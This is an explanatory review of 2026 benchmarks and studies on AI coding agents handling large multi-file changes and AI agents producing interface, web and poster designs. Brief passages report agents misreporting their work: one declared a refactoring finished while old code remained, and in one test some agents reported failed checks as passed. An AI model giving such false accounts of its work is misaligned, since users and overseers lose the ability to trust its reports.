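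The best result, 41.2%, came from GPT-5.2 in a harness called OpenHands. In a plainer harness, the same model completed only 21.8% of the tasks. It took about 25 steps per task, compared with 115 in OpenHands, so it evidently gave up or declared success much sooner. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands completed 75% of the C tasks and 19% of the Java tasks, but these figures are imprecise because each language had only 20 to 26 tasks. Scale Labs has a similar test based on ten production repositories, and the top models scored well under 50% on it as of June 2026.

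To see how agents failed, Shi and colleagues compared the number of files that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 edited with the number in the human solutions. The numbers were close for changes of up to about five files, but the agents edited fewer files than people did on larger changes. Nine in ten human solutions touched 20 files or fewer, while nine in ten agent solutions touched 10 or fewer. The agents often found and edited the core files, then stopped before they reached the code that calls them, the configuration files, the documentation and the sample data used by tests. These incomplete changes left the program inconsistent and its tests failing, although an agent can sometimes solve a task neatly with fewer edits than a person.

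The largest task, the 244-file change to NASA's F Prime, shows how this can happen. The old shared header held basic number types, project settings and much else, so changing one setting meant recompiling almost everything. Many of the 244 files are ordinary C++ files that a search for the old header's name will find. Others are build settings, or templates that F Prime uses to generate more C++ code. An agent that searches only C++ files will miss the templates. If the old header is still in place, a file that still refers to it may compile without a warning.

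The test also limits each agent to 300 steps and $10. An agent that spent one step on each of the 244 files would have 56 left for reading the code, running the tests and fixing mistakes. To succeed, an agent would have to write a script that makes most of the edits at once, as a human developer probably would.

An agent that has lost track of the task does not recover by taking more steps. For both models Shi and colleagues examined, failed attempts took more rounds than successful ones. In the long failures, agents repeatedly reread files, made edits, failed tests and undid the edits, but never got to the files they had left out.

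### How agents search, and when they stop looking

An agent may fail to change a file because it never finds it, or because it finds it but does not recognise that it needs changing. Better search helps with the first problem. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 restructuring tasks in Python, each affecting between 2 and 31 files. With ordinary text search and file tools, the model Qwen3.6 Flash completed 73% of the tasks. When given a searchable index that stored code in complete units, such as whole functions, it completed 86%, but with an index that cut the code into fixed lengths, often in the middle of a function, it completed only 57%. Fragmented search results can be worse than none, because a fragment may not show which function it belongs to or where its values come from.

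The better index raised the scores of all four models tested, by an average of 9.5 percentage points. Each model ran only once, and all four were mid-priced, so stronger agents may gain less.

The wording of the request mattered even more. The 73% rate came from instructions that specified what to change, where and how. When the instructions gave only the kind of change, the rate fell to 48%, and the better index raised it only to 56%. This makes the results of Shi and colleagues look worse for the agents, because those agents had descriptions far more precise than the notes developers usually write for one another.

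Agents also stop looking too early. In April 2026, an engineer writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project, tested Claude Opus 4.6 with three kinds of search on nine Kubernetes bugs. The agent often found the right files but missed a related change. In one case, two sorting routines needed the same correction, and the agent that relied on an index alone corrected only one. In another, agents found a partial fix already in the code and stopped there. Nine bugs with a limit of five minutes each are weak evidence on their own, but the larger test showed the same pattern.

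According to *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), automated searches most often miss new test files and documentation written as prose. A search cannot find a test file that does not exist yet, and a user guide may describe a feature without naming the functions behind it. Agents reliably find reference pages that a tool generates from a single source file, because the connection is explicit.

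### The right place and the wrong change

Agents would still fail many tasks even if they found every file. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents did with the human repair in 16,758 attempts at bug fixes. In two of the harnesses, the five stronger models edited at least half of the functions that the human repair changed, but wrote the wrong code, in 60% to 69% of their failures on SWE-bench Verified.

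When the researchers examined 914 such failures, they found that in about 40% the agent had abandoned or damaged its own earlier progress. In five cases, the agent had written exactly the same fix as a human and then overwritten it. Restoring the earlier version made all five pass.

These results come from older models such as GPT-5, and from repairs that average 1.4 files, so an agent had few files to find. On a second set of bugs, which covered four programming languages, agents never opened enough of the right files in 47% of failures, compared with 19% on the first set. Failure to find the right code accounts for a larger share of failures when the repositories are more varied, and presumably also when a change spans more files.

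*Scrouting* (2026) seems to point the other way. In that study, a small model first lists the files that a task will probably involve. Its list was complete for only 24.8% of 266 tasks, but on average the lists contained nearly the same share of the needed files for tasks the system failed (55%) as for those it solved (57.5%). This is weaker evidence about agents than it appears, because a coding agent can find files that the small model left out. It does show that an attempt can succeed despite a poor initial list.

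The clearest evidence on larger changes comes from tasks that span several repositories. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 features and bug fixes that each required changes to two or three repositories, with a median of 13 files and 416 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, completing 42.5% of the tasks. It got at least one repository completely right in 83% of all tasks, but in about half of those it got at least one other repository wrong.

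The researchers read the records of the agent's 69 failures. In 38%, the agent did not recognise every repository that needed changing. In one task, it had to add a feature to the toolkits that the company Sentry offers for Go, Python and Ruby, but it changed only the one for Go. In 3%, it knew what to do but did not do it. In the remaining 59%, it changed every necessary repository but still got something wrong. One of those mistakes would have been hard for the agent to detect. Two programs had to exchange structured information about errors, but the agent made both use plain text. Its own tests also used plain text, so they passed.

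Wang and colleagues also took 89 of the tasks and started the agent afresh in each repository, with the same request but without access to the others. The agent completed 60% of the repositories it had failed to touch when working on everything together, but only 9% of those it had changed incorrectly. Limiting an agent to one repository at a time therefore helps much more with work it forgot than with work it misunderstood.

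Agents are also more likely to notice that something is missing when the new code closely resembles the old. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes an agent that reported a refactoring of a commercial TypeScript program as finished while parts of the old version remained. To investigate, the developers took finished refactorings of the same program, removed one behavioural check from each, and asked agents to verify the work. The agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions where the refactoring had only moved code to new files, but in only 8 of 74 where it had rewritten 2,782 lines.

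That difference may come from the length of the rewrite as well as its form, and all the evidence comes from one company's program. But in a third example, where the rewritten code kept each old check as a separate rule, agents restored the missing check in all 11 sessions. This helps explain why Sumner's file-by-file translation worked as well as it did, since his reviewing agents could compare each piece of Rust with the Zig it replaced.

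### Whether more agents help

Splitting a large change among several agents to avoid forgotten files has had mixed results. Ben Amor and colleagues let the agent in their 100 Python tasks hand work to sub-agents whenever it chose to. It completed 66% of the tasks, compared with 73% alone and 86% with the better index. Twenty tasks succeeded with the index and failed with sub-agents, and none did the reverse. The agent used sub-agents in only 81 of the tasks, but it completed just 70% of those.

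Wang and colleagues also divided the work, in effect, when they ran the agent on each repository separately, and the overall result was slightly worse. The agent solved 36 of the 89 tasks when it worked on all the repositories together and 32 when it worked on each alone, which took about three times as many calls to the model. Working separately raised the success rate on bug fixes from 34% to 45% but lowered it on new features from 43% to 32%. A bug can often be repaired within one repository, but a feature usually requires compatible changes across repositories, and an agent that sees only one of them has to guess what will change in the others.

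A fixed procedure appears to work better than leaving the agent to delegate as it likes. *CodeMeepo* (2026) describes a migration system with eight specialised roles, in which ordinary software decides which agent works next and the agents must pass the tests from earlier milestones again at each new one. The system had the highest test pass rate on all nine programs its developers tried. On one of them, a background service in commercial use, it passed all 105 tests, while a rival system passed 53. During that migration, comparisons with the old program uncovered missing work and added four milestones to the plan. Omissions of this kind leave other large changes unfinished. The developers ran the evaluation themselves, on a small number of programs, but the result fits Sumner's experience with Bun.

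### Whether the tests are too strict

Much of the work that Hong and colleagues score as zero would be useful to a team with an engineer on hand. At its best setting, Claude Opus 5 passed 93% of the fixed checks on average. Someone who knew that the React site failed one check out of 21,769 could probably correct the address quickly. The agents in Hong and colleagues' test never saw which checks they had failed, whereas Sumner's agents could read each failing test and work through the list.

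All-or-nothing scoring is still right for judging whether a team can use the result without looking at it, because a person who does not know which check fails cannot repair it. The agents also had the original program throughout and could have compared its output with their own. Claude Opus 5 found a fault in about 41% of its searches through migrations written by the same model. So a good part of the gap comes from agents that stop before they have checked their work thoroughly, and a second agent told to look for faults could probably close some of it.

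The agents also had a very small budget. Opus 5 spent about $75 per task at its best setting. The programs in the language tasks average 17,000 lines, so even if those tasks cost twice as much as the rest, they would cost less than $10 per thousand lines of old code. The Bun project spent about $300 per thousand lines, and much of that paid for reviewing and correcting, which one agent with a deadline of 30 hours or less has little room to do. These results therefore show how much the Bun project's success depended on the setup around its agents, not that the success was a fluke.

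It is also unclear how well a person would do, because the tasks come without a reference solution. Nobody has shown that an experienced engineer's migration would pass if the same six agents searched it for flaws. A failed attempt may be a bad port, or it may have only a small flaw of the kind human teams often ship and fix later.

Scoring a single attempt is easier to defend. Scale AI found that models were two to three times as likely to succeed in at least one of three attempts as in all three. A team could benefit from this by running several attempts and keeping the best, but only if it had a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

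A stronger objection is that these models are out of date, especially in the study by Shi and colleagues, where GPT-5.2 had the best result. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have successors. The new models do better, but they are still not dependable without supervision. In September 2026, Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks from companies' private code, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. Ten tasks is a very small sample, and Specific Labs designed the test.

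*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) provides better evidence on the newest models, from November. Engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to 87 unfamiliar projects, with a median of 148 words per request and 471 changed lines per solution. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Those scores include credit for partly correct work, so they are not comparable to the 41.2% or the 5.4%. Pigott also chose tasks that are difficult for current models, which lowers the scores. But each model attempted every task five times, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit on all five attempts.

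## The case that agents can produce professional interface designs

An AI agent can now produce all the screens of a mobile app from a written brief, as an editable file in the design tool Figma. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao et al., 2026) gave eleven models 84 briefs that called for 783 screens in total. Professional designers then compared the results in pairs, without knowing which model had made each one. In results from November, Claude Opus 5.5 won 78% of its comparisons.

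### From a brief to a finished file

Figma stores a design as a tree of layers. A screen is a frame that contains smaller frames, such as cards or menus, which contain text and shapes. Designers save the parts they reuse, such as buttons, as components, so that one edit updates every copy. In March 2026, Figma let outside agents create and change these layers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software.

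All eleven models ran in Claude Code with four tools. One confirms which Figma account the agent is using, one lists a file's layers, one takes a screenshot, and one runs short JavaScript programs that draw or change things on the canvas. The researchers excluded tools that turn web code into Figma layers, so the agents had to build everything directly in Figma.

One of the briefs is for Foodgo, an app for ordering burgers. The agent receives a four-page Figma file containing the written requirements, the brand's colours and typefaces, a few basic components such as a button and a text field, and the pictures and icons. Each of the four product screens must show the burger's picture, name, rating, preparation time and description, controls for portion size and spice level, and a button labelled "Order Now". The agent decides how to arrange these elements. One model put the picture in its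 own area and the options in compact grids, while another combined the picture and description in one large card with the options in rows below.

The agent reads the four pages, then writes a program that draws part of a screen. It takes a screenshot, looks for problems such as text running off the edge, and writes another program to fix them. Once the screens are drawn, it links them so that tapping "Order Now" opens the next one. Nobody answers questions during a run, and each run can last at most 90 minutes, which is just under ten minutes per screen for an average task. The result is a design with clickable links. Unlike the web applications in the test by Guo and colleagues, it doesn't have to work as software.

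The researchers derived the briefs from public, human-made Figma files. Designers checked that each brief was complete and that several layouts could satisfy it. The agents never saw the original layouts.

### How the eleven models scored

A program first checks that every required screen exists and that none is blank. A design that fails gets no score until a corrected or new version passes, so the scores don't measure how often an agent failed to finish.

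Three AI models then grade each design against a rubric of 22 criteria worth 53 points in total. Each model sees the screenshots and a summary of the layers, and grades the whole design three times. The criteria include whether users can find the main action, whether related information is together and whether the layers have meaningful names. The rubric defines each point level. For example, a card or dialog earns three points for its arrangement if everything lines up and the groups are clear, two if there are small flaws, and none if overlaps make it unusable.

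As a separate measure, the designers compared two designs for the same brief side by side and voted for the better one overall. They could also open the editable files. The table gives Huang and colleagues' results, with rubric scores as percentages of the available points.

| Model | Designers' win rate | Elo rating | Whole rubric | Layout | File quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.0% | 1219.59 | 86.7% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
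| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 1137.98 | 85.7% | 87.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.2% | 1077.07 | 81.9% | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.0% | 1075.38 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 66.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 1000.65 | 78.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 48.8% | 995.69 | 75.6% | 64.4% | 81.1% |
| SenseNova 6.8 Flash | 47.9% | 990.14 | 76.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.8% | 980.77 | 79.1% | 74.5% | 71.4% |
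| GLM-5.3 Flash | 46.8% | 980.77 | 76.6% | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.3% | 830.87 | 68.9% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.4% | 701.23 | 68.4% | 55.1% | 71.4% |

Opus scored 86.7%, losing about seven of the 53 points, and a lost point usually reflects a local flaw that leaves the screen usable. Scores varied most on layout, from 55.1% to 87.5%. Every model scored above 80% on consistency, so even the weak ones mostly made similar buttons look alike, but they had far more trouble sizing and placing elements. Models differed little on welcome screens, which usually have one message and one button, and more on dashboards and payment screens, where emphasising one element can weaken another.

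Two of the three grading models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also being tested, so they may have scored their own work too highly. Such bias can't explain Opus's first place, because Opus led by a wider margin in the designers' preferences than in the rubric scores. The researchers work at SenseTime, which makes SenseNova, but that model ranked in the middle.

The rubric scores also ranked the models in roughly the same order as the designers' ratings. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, the two rankings put 48 in the same order and six in opposite orders, and the designers' ratings tied the remaining pair. All six reversals are among the five models from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3 Flash, which the designers barely distinguished. The rubric is much less reliable for picking the better of two designs, where its scores matched the designers' choices 76.6% of the time. The detailed criteria still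 help, since the same judges matched the designers only 65.6% of the time when they gave one overall score without any criteria.

### What the ratings mean without a human designer

An Elo rating can be turned back into a chance of winning. If designs A and B come from models with ratings *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ, the chance that a designer prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400))

Opus has a rating of 1219.59, and Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3 Flash both have 980.77. Under the Elo formula, that gives Opus about an 80% chance of beating either of them. Its chance is 62% against GPT-6 Astra and 95% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Kimi K3, the best of the five middle models, has only a 53% chance of beating the lowest-rated of them.

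Elo ratings are relative, so adding 500 to every rating would change none of these predictions. The table has no row for human designers, so its ratings are not tied to professional standards.

Huang and colleagues had an obvious source for such a row, since each brief came from a design that a person had made. The published results are compatible with those originals earning a rating of 1,600, in which case designers would have chosen Opus's version over the original about one time in ten, or 1,220, in which case they would have chosen Opus's version half the time.

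The rubric scores are a partial answer, because they do not depend on the other contestants. Opus earned 92% of the points for visual presentation, where full marks require clear text, restrained colour and a balanced composition. This is good evidence that the work is competent, but weaker evidence that a demanding client would choose it, since only one of the 22 criteria covers overall polish and appeal, and it is worth two of the 53 points.

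### The habits of the best model

In every run, Opus 5.5 inspected the design system (a product's shared set of colours, typefaces and components) before drawing anything. Fable 5.1, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.3 Flash inspected it in only 14% to 29% of runs, even though the instructions told every agent to read the design system's pages and reuse its components. Fable 5.1 had the best score in Specific Labs' test of coding on private repositories, so its middling result here may be due as much to poor preparation as to a lack of ability. It also cost more to run than Opus 5.5.

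Opus also built screens that are easier to change. It used Figma's auto layout about once for every new frame. With auto layout, a button widens when someone replaces "Pay" with a longer word, and the elements next to it move over. The two GPT models mostly gave each element fixed coordinates. Their screens can look just as good, but a designer who lengthens a label may have to move everything around it by hand.

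This difference decided first place on the rubric. File quality, which covers the naming and nesting of layers, accounts for only four of the 53 points. GPT-6 Astra was very slightly ahead of Opus on the other 49 and worked much faster. The designers could open the files, which may partly explain why they preferred Opus more clearly than the scores suggest.

Screenshots can hide large differences of this kind. For an app called Oloha Local, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored almost the same for appearance, about 19 out of 26. Both drew a neat section listing the languages a tour guide speaks. In Sonnet's file, the section is a single named frame, which a designer can find and drag elsewhere. In DeepSeek's file, the heading, labels and bars are ungrouped, so a designer has to select them one by one. On the criterion for nested layers, Sonnet scored the full two points and DeepSeek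 scored 0.11.

### The faults that remain

Designers who inspected the agents' work found several recurring faults. Agents often failed to fit a supplied picture to the screen, which left large gaps, or placed pictures over text. They drew progress bars that did not match the numbers beside them. When a screen had a lot of content, they squeezed it into one view instead of letting it scroll.

The researchers then searched the model judges' written comments for such problems. They found excessive empty space in 70% of runs, contradictions in data or logic in 68%, uneven spacing or misalignment in 65%, overlapping elements in 55%, and cut-off or overflowing content in 54%.

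These rates sound worse than they are, because a single fault counts against the whole run and runs average 9.3 screens. If empty gaps occurred independently on each screen, a chance of about 12% per screen would produce a rate of 70% per run. The rates also combine strong and weak models. Still, someone has to check every screen to find the bad ones, and most of the agents' designs would need corrections before a team could use them.

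The leading models made some of these mistakes too. GPT-6 Astra designed a rewards card labeled as having four of eight stamps earned, but all eight cup icons look identical. It also gave a carousel two arrows that both point right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drew the back button differently on two screens of the same app. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out the thin lines on a stock chart that mark each period's highest and lowest prices, which Opus included. Without them, the chart would be much less useful to a trader.

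Training can reduce some of these faults. Huang and colleagues deliberately damaged good Figma screens in 20 ways, such as shrinking text or shifting a label off centre, and had Claude Opus 5 find and repair the damage without a list of what was wrong. They then trained a small Qwen model on 1,485 recordings of these repairs. In 100 comparisons on new briefs, designers preferred the trained model's work 90 times and the original Qwen model's twice, with eight ties. This shows that a model can learn a good deal about layout from examples of repair, but the original Qwen model was weak, so the same method might not improve Opus.

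### What people do with these tools

Most people who use agents for design guide them as they work. Figma has its own agent on the canvas, and people create or change elements by describing what they want, according to heise online's *Figma expands screen design app with AI agent*. Fast Company Middle East reports that users can control individual buttons and icons. In June 2026, the agent also began building reusable tools on request, such as one that imports a web page into the canvas, according to Design Compass' *Figma Design Agent Upgrade* (2026).

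Another Figma product, Figma Make, turns a conversation into an interactive prototype and its code. In *Figma Make* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks recommends it for user-testing prototypes because it builds them with the real components of a company's design system, so they closely resemble the finished app.

Anthropic launched a rival, Claude Design, in April 2026. Anthropic explained at the launch that users describe what they need and Claude makes a first version, which they can refine by commenting on particular elements, editing the text directly, or moving sliders that Claude creates for spacing and colour. Claude can also build a design system from a company's code and design files and apply it to later projects. *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors* (Tarre, 2026) reports that since June, Claude has checked each design against that system before showing it. Tarre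 also reports Anthropic's figure of more than a million users in the first week, which suggests interest but is little evidence of quality.

These products make it easier to try out several ideas. Vonk (2026) complains in *Artboards in your terminal* that an ordinary conversation with a coding agent yields only one design, "the one the model reached for first". In August, Anthropic added a command to Claude Code that offers several editable designs, and Claude builds the one the user picks. Prototypes also take less work. In conventional tools, a designer who wants a clickable prototype has to draw every state of every screen and connect them by hand. Nate Parrott, who built Claude Design, says in Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* that he can now give Claude the pictures and tell it to make them work.

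Edwin Morris, a designer at the trading firm Jane Street, has less of a stake in the product. In a February 2026 piece for the firm, *I design with Claude more than Figma now*, he describes years of disappointment with AI tools. He had once asked Gemini for wireframes (rough sketches of screens) and thrown them all away. When he joined the firm in mid-2025, Claude failed at anything larger than small fixes. By the time he wrote the piece, he was using it to build working features in the firm's code, some with changes of more than 2,000 lines. For some new apps, he no longer opened Figma.

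One of these features lets staff type a request in plain English and have a model turn it into a database query. Morris used the prototype for days, adding keyboard shortcuts and rewording messages as he went. At his previous job, he says, such refinements would have taken days or weeks of discussion with engineers, or never happened. He sees a drawback for his colleagues, who receive a finished feature to review and may feel they no longer have a say in what it does. He now adds a note to each prototype saying it is still a proposal.

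Morris's account is convincing about speed and about how much more a designer can do alone. But he chose the problems and judged every version himself, so the taste in the result was mostly his.

### A trial with designers and product managers

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, September 2026) reports a randomized trial of Figma Make. The researchers all work for Figma, and an outside firm, MeasuringU, recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The participants were 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do but don't usually draw its screens. Half of each group could use Figma Make, and the other half worked by hand in Figma.

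Everyone began with the same design for a social media app and a picture of the desired result. They had to turn a light screen dark, add a "Help & Support" option to a menu, and make a comment panel open when someone taps an icon. A moderator stopped the clock once the work matched the picture. The table gives the estimated effect of access to Figma Make, and an asterisk marks effects that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

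| Task | Designers: completion rate | Designers: time | Managers: completion rate | Managers: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark version | −7.0 points | 1:21 slower | +8.6 points | 3:13 faster |
| Menu option | −10.9 points | 1:10 faster | +12.5 points | 4:34 faster* |
| Comment panel | +1.6 points | 7:41 faster* | +38.1 points* | 15:00 faster* |
| All three | −5.4 points | 7:30 faster* | +19.7 points* | 22:46 faster* |

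Product managers benefited a lot from Figma Make. Overall, 56% of them finished the comment panel, and the estimated effect implies that about 75% succeeded with the tool and 37% without it. Across all three tasks, the tool reduced the time they took by 35%. In a second analysis, product managers using Figma Make were only about four and a half minutes slower than designers working by hand.

The result for designers is much less clear. They saved 17% of their time overall, but the plausible range for the saving runs from almost nothing to about 15 minutes. The second analysis puts it at only three minutes, which could easily be due to chance. Stewart and colleagues conclude that there was no significant overall saving. Figma had reason to hope for a better result, which makes this one more believable.

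The times include only finished tasks, which probably affects the two groups differently. Figma Make helped some managers finish who would otherwise have given up. Those managers were probably slow, so the true time saving for managers may be larger. Among designers, slightly fewer finished the two short tasks with the tool. That difference comes from just three failed attempts, but if it is real, the average left out some slow attempts and made the tool look faster than it was. The tool also sometimes failed to display a design and needed another prompt, which added to the times.

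The trial provides little evidence about quality, because all participants copied the same picture and no independent expert graded the results. When participants rated their own work, 20% of those with Figma Make thought their designs were much better than they could have made outside the study, compared with 2% of those without it. Among designers alone, there was no significant difference. Designers also found the tasks no easier with the tool, while managers found them clearly easier.

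Experienced designers also have the least to gain from agents on small edits to an existing screen, because describing a change can take as long as making it. Designers saved significant time only on the comment panel, which took them an average of 24 minutes. The agents in Huang and colleagues' test had 90 minutes to design about nine whole screens. Designers may therefore save much more time on larger jobs, unless correcting the agent's mistakes takes up the time saved.

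## The case that AI design work still falls short

Critics say that agents given a finished design often build something different, that agents that choose the look themselves tend to choose the same one, and that work that looks good on a screen can fail when someone has to print or use it. Many designers add that the most important part of their job comes before any drawing.

### Building the design that was asked for

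The lowest scores come from the test by Guo and colleagues, in which agents turn Figma designs into working web applications. In June 2026, the *VISTA Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5 first of nine models, with a score of 0.274 out of 1. Every agent received a picture of each page and a simplified copy of its Figma layers.

That score doesn't mean that 27% of the buttons worked, because each control's marks for location and behaviour are multiplied. A control that earns 0.7 for each adds only 0.49. An app that fails to start scores zero, so an agent that averaged 0.30 on nine apps and couldn't launch the tenth would average 0.27 overall.

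The June figure is also out of date and was probably too low. In September, Guo and colleagues published results for 14 models on 18 web and mobile apps. Grok 4.6 scored highest on the web apps, at 0.553, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the mobile apps, at 0.378. Better models explain little of the rise in web scores, because the same model, Fable 5, went from 0.274 to 0.533.

A change in the scoring probably explains much of it. One way to test a link is to check whether the page's address changes after a click, but many sites update the screen without changing the address, and others change the address and then show a fallback page. On 24 controls, the results of that method matched human raters' judgments only half the time. The researchers now check what appears on the screen, and those results matched the raters' judgments 88% of the time.

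Even on the new scores, the best agent falls far short of producing a faithful, working copy, and agents still place controls more reliably than they make them work. They also seem to make little use of the designs they receive. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had pictures and layer data as well as a written description, they used their tools about 70 times per task instead of 54, but their scores changed by no more than 0.023. In 8.3% of runs, the agent reported that a failed check had passed. One agent reported successful login and page checks for a job board, although a missing program had stopped its test script early.

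Guo and colleagues have also questioned one of their earlier measures. GPT-5.5 had led on visual resemblance as measured by CLIP, but on a sample of 20 apps, CLIP scores barely correlated (0.04) with people's ratings of how closely the pages followed the design. CLIP scores are sensitive to photographs, which agents often replace with placeholders. The location score did much better, with a correlation of 0.66 on 40 apps.

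*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,526 tasks that involved building, editing or repairing websites. To grade a new site, Claude Code opens it in a browser, works through a fixed checklist, and gives separate marks for whether the site runs, whether it does what the description specifies, and how it looks. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest for looks, with 64.07 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.26.

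These scores are stricter than they appear. Lei and colleagues combine checklist items with a harmonic mean, which pulls the overall score towards the worst item. A site with full marks on two items and 2 out of 10 on a third scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would be 73%. A site that won't build gets zero for both function and appearance. If only some pages display, the grader scores the appearance of those pages. A low design score can therefore result from ugly pages or missing ones.

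The researchers call appearance the most persistent weakness and write that it is the lowest of the three scores for all ten models, in both building and editing. Their results support this for editing, but in building only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored lowest on appearance. The other eight models scored lowest on following the description, where Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.83 on easy tasks to 37.64 on hard ones. So the evidence that appearance lags behind function is weaker than the paper suggests, though the models still did not score well on appearance.

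All ten models date from 2025, and in May 2026 the test's project page, run by NJU-LINK, still showed the same leaders. Other tests don't fully fill this gap. *Figma2Code* found that commercial models copied the appearance of a design fairly well, but their layouts adapted poorly to other screen sizes and their code was hard to maintain. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) calls for a shared way to run and score these tests, because results from different papers can't yet be compared. A score of 0.553 on one test and 64 on another is therefore not evidence of progress.

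### Websites that look alike

A website can work perfectly and still look like hundreds of others. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) examines 73 websites that graduate students built with AI, mostly on a platform called Lovable. Each student worked for a different real business. These included taco trucks, a yoga studio, a veterinary clinic and a Saudi industrial contractor. The students' grades depended partly on avoiding "generic AI aesthetics".

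The researchers used a vision model to measure how similar the homepages were, then grouped the most similar ones. Six groups covered 64 of the 73 sites. The largest group contained 21 sites with a banner above a grid of identical cards, including sites for two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app. About half of all the sites used the typeface Inter.

The count of six groups is unreliable, since other reasonable settings produced from three to twelve. A measure that doesn't depend on grouping gave about 12 distinct designs. On a comparable scale, there were about 22 distinct types of business.

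Nine students also recorded themselves at work. They judged each new version quickly, with words like "good" or "cute", and only 3.4% of their 440 spoken verdicts concerned originality. Another AI model did the initial sorting, so the figure is approximate. But it suggests how the sameness arises, because the software decides whatever the user doesn't specify. In the survey, students with more typical sites were about as satisfied as the others. A person who sees only one site can't tell that 20 classmates have the same one. For this reason, Shin, Lee and Gao (2026) argue in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* that tools should make users stop and question the first result.

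The study had no comparable set of sites made without AI. This is a serious gap because the students shared a teacher, a set of examples and a type of website that tends to look the same anyway. *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* records that, before generative AI, bloggers were already asking why all websites look the same and blaming templates and shared code. Nobody has checked whether people see the similarities that the vision model detected.

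Adrian Krebs's *design slop report* has a similar weakness. Krebs used a program to look for stock patterns on about 500 sites that people had presented on the forum Hacker News. It found colour gradients on 28.0% of them, a centred headline in a plain typeface on 23.5%, and a grid of identical cards with icons on 20.1%. The program would also flag a page that someone built by hand from the same popular components.

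Sameness also may not hurt the individual business. Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred typical designs at first and came to prefer unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. Sameness does little harm to a barber whose customers visit the site once to find the opening hours, and more to a company that wants people to recognise it.

### Image models against award winners

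*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested originality more directly by giving image models the same assignments as prize-winning designers. These models produce flat pictures, not editable files or working pages, so the results apply more to posters and packaging than to apps.

The researchers began with 100 posters from a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 333 works from the ADC Annual Awards, an international competition in fields including packaging, books and branding. GPT-6.1 Sol studied a picture of each work and any public information about it, then wrote a short brief that gave the subject and purpose but left out the winner's solution. One brief asks for a poster for a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal. The poster must present the event as a collective swim and make clear that swimmers need a ticket, but the designer chooses the colours, lettering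 and imagery. An automatic review rejected briefs that gave away too much, and the researchers rewrote the ones that kept failing. They later dropped 30 ADC briefs because at least one model had refused to make an image.

Six models each made one picture per brief. GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the winning works and the generated pictures one at a time, without being told who had made them. It scored five qualities, with originality worth 30% of the total. The table gives Chen and colleagues' average scores out of 100.

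| | Posters: overall | Posters: originality | Posters: visual organisation | ADC: overall | ADC: originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning works | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 65.4 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 80.2 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
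| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 61.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 61.8 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 65.3 |

All six models trailed the winners on originality, by between 4 and 16 points. Only ArtArk beat the winners overall, and it would fall behind them if originality made up more than about 43% of the score for posters, or 36% for the ADC works. Chen and colleagues publish their code under the name ArtArk-AI, so ArtArk may be their own model.

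More surprisingly, the others came close. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst was less than a point behind on the ADC works and outscored the winner on 122 of 303 briefs. That is impressive if the judge is right, since the winning designs were among the best of the year. Most clients don't need prize-winning work, and Chen and colleagues didn't include an ordinary professional, who might also have trailed on originality.

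However, there are good reasons to doubt the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. It gave the winning posters lower marks for visual organisation than every model's posters, and it placed the prize-winning poster for the Vienna swim below all six generated ones. The winners may have sacrificed order for effect, or the judge may give higher marks to tidy, legible layouts than to the kind of poster that wins prizes. No designers scored the pictures, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

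The winning works were also at a disadvantage because the judge saw only the first picture on each work's award page, which might be a detail or a single frame from a film. In interactive and experiential design, where one still picture shows the least, the models' averages beat the winners' in 11 of 12 comparisons, though each category had only four works. In packaging, which had 32 works, all six models scored 3 to 9 points below the winners. The packaging result fits the critics' case better than the overall averages do.

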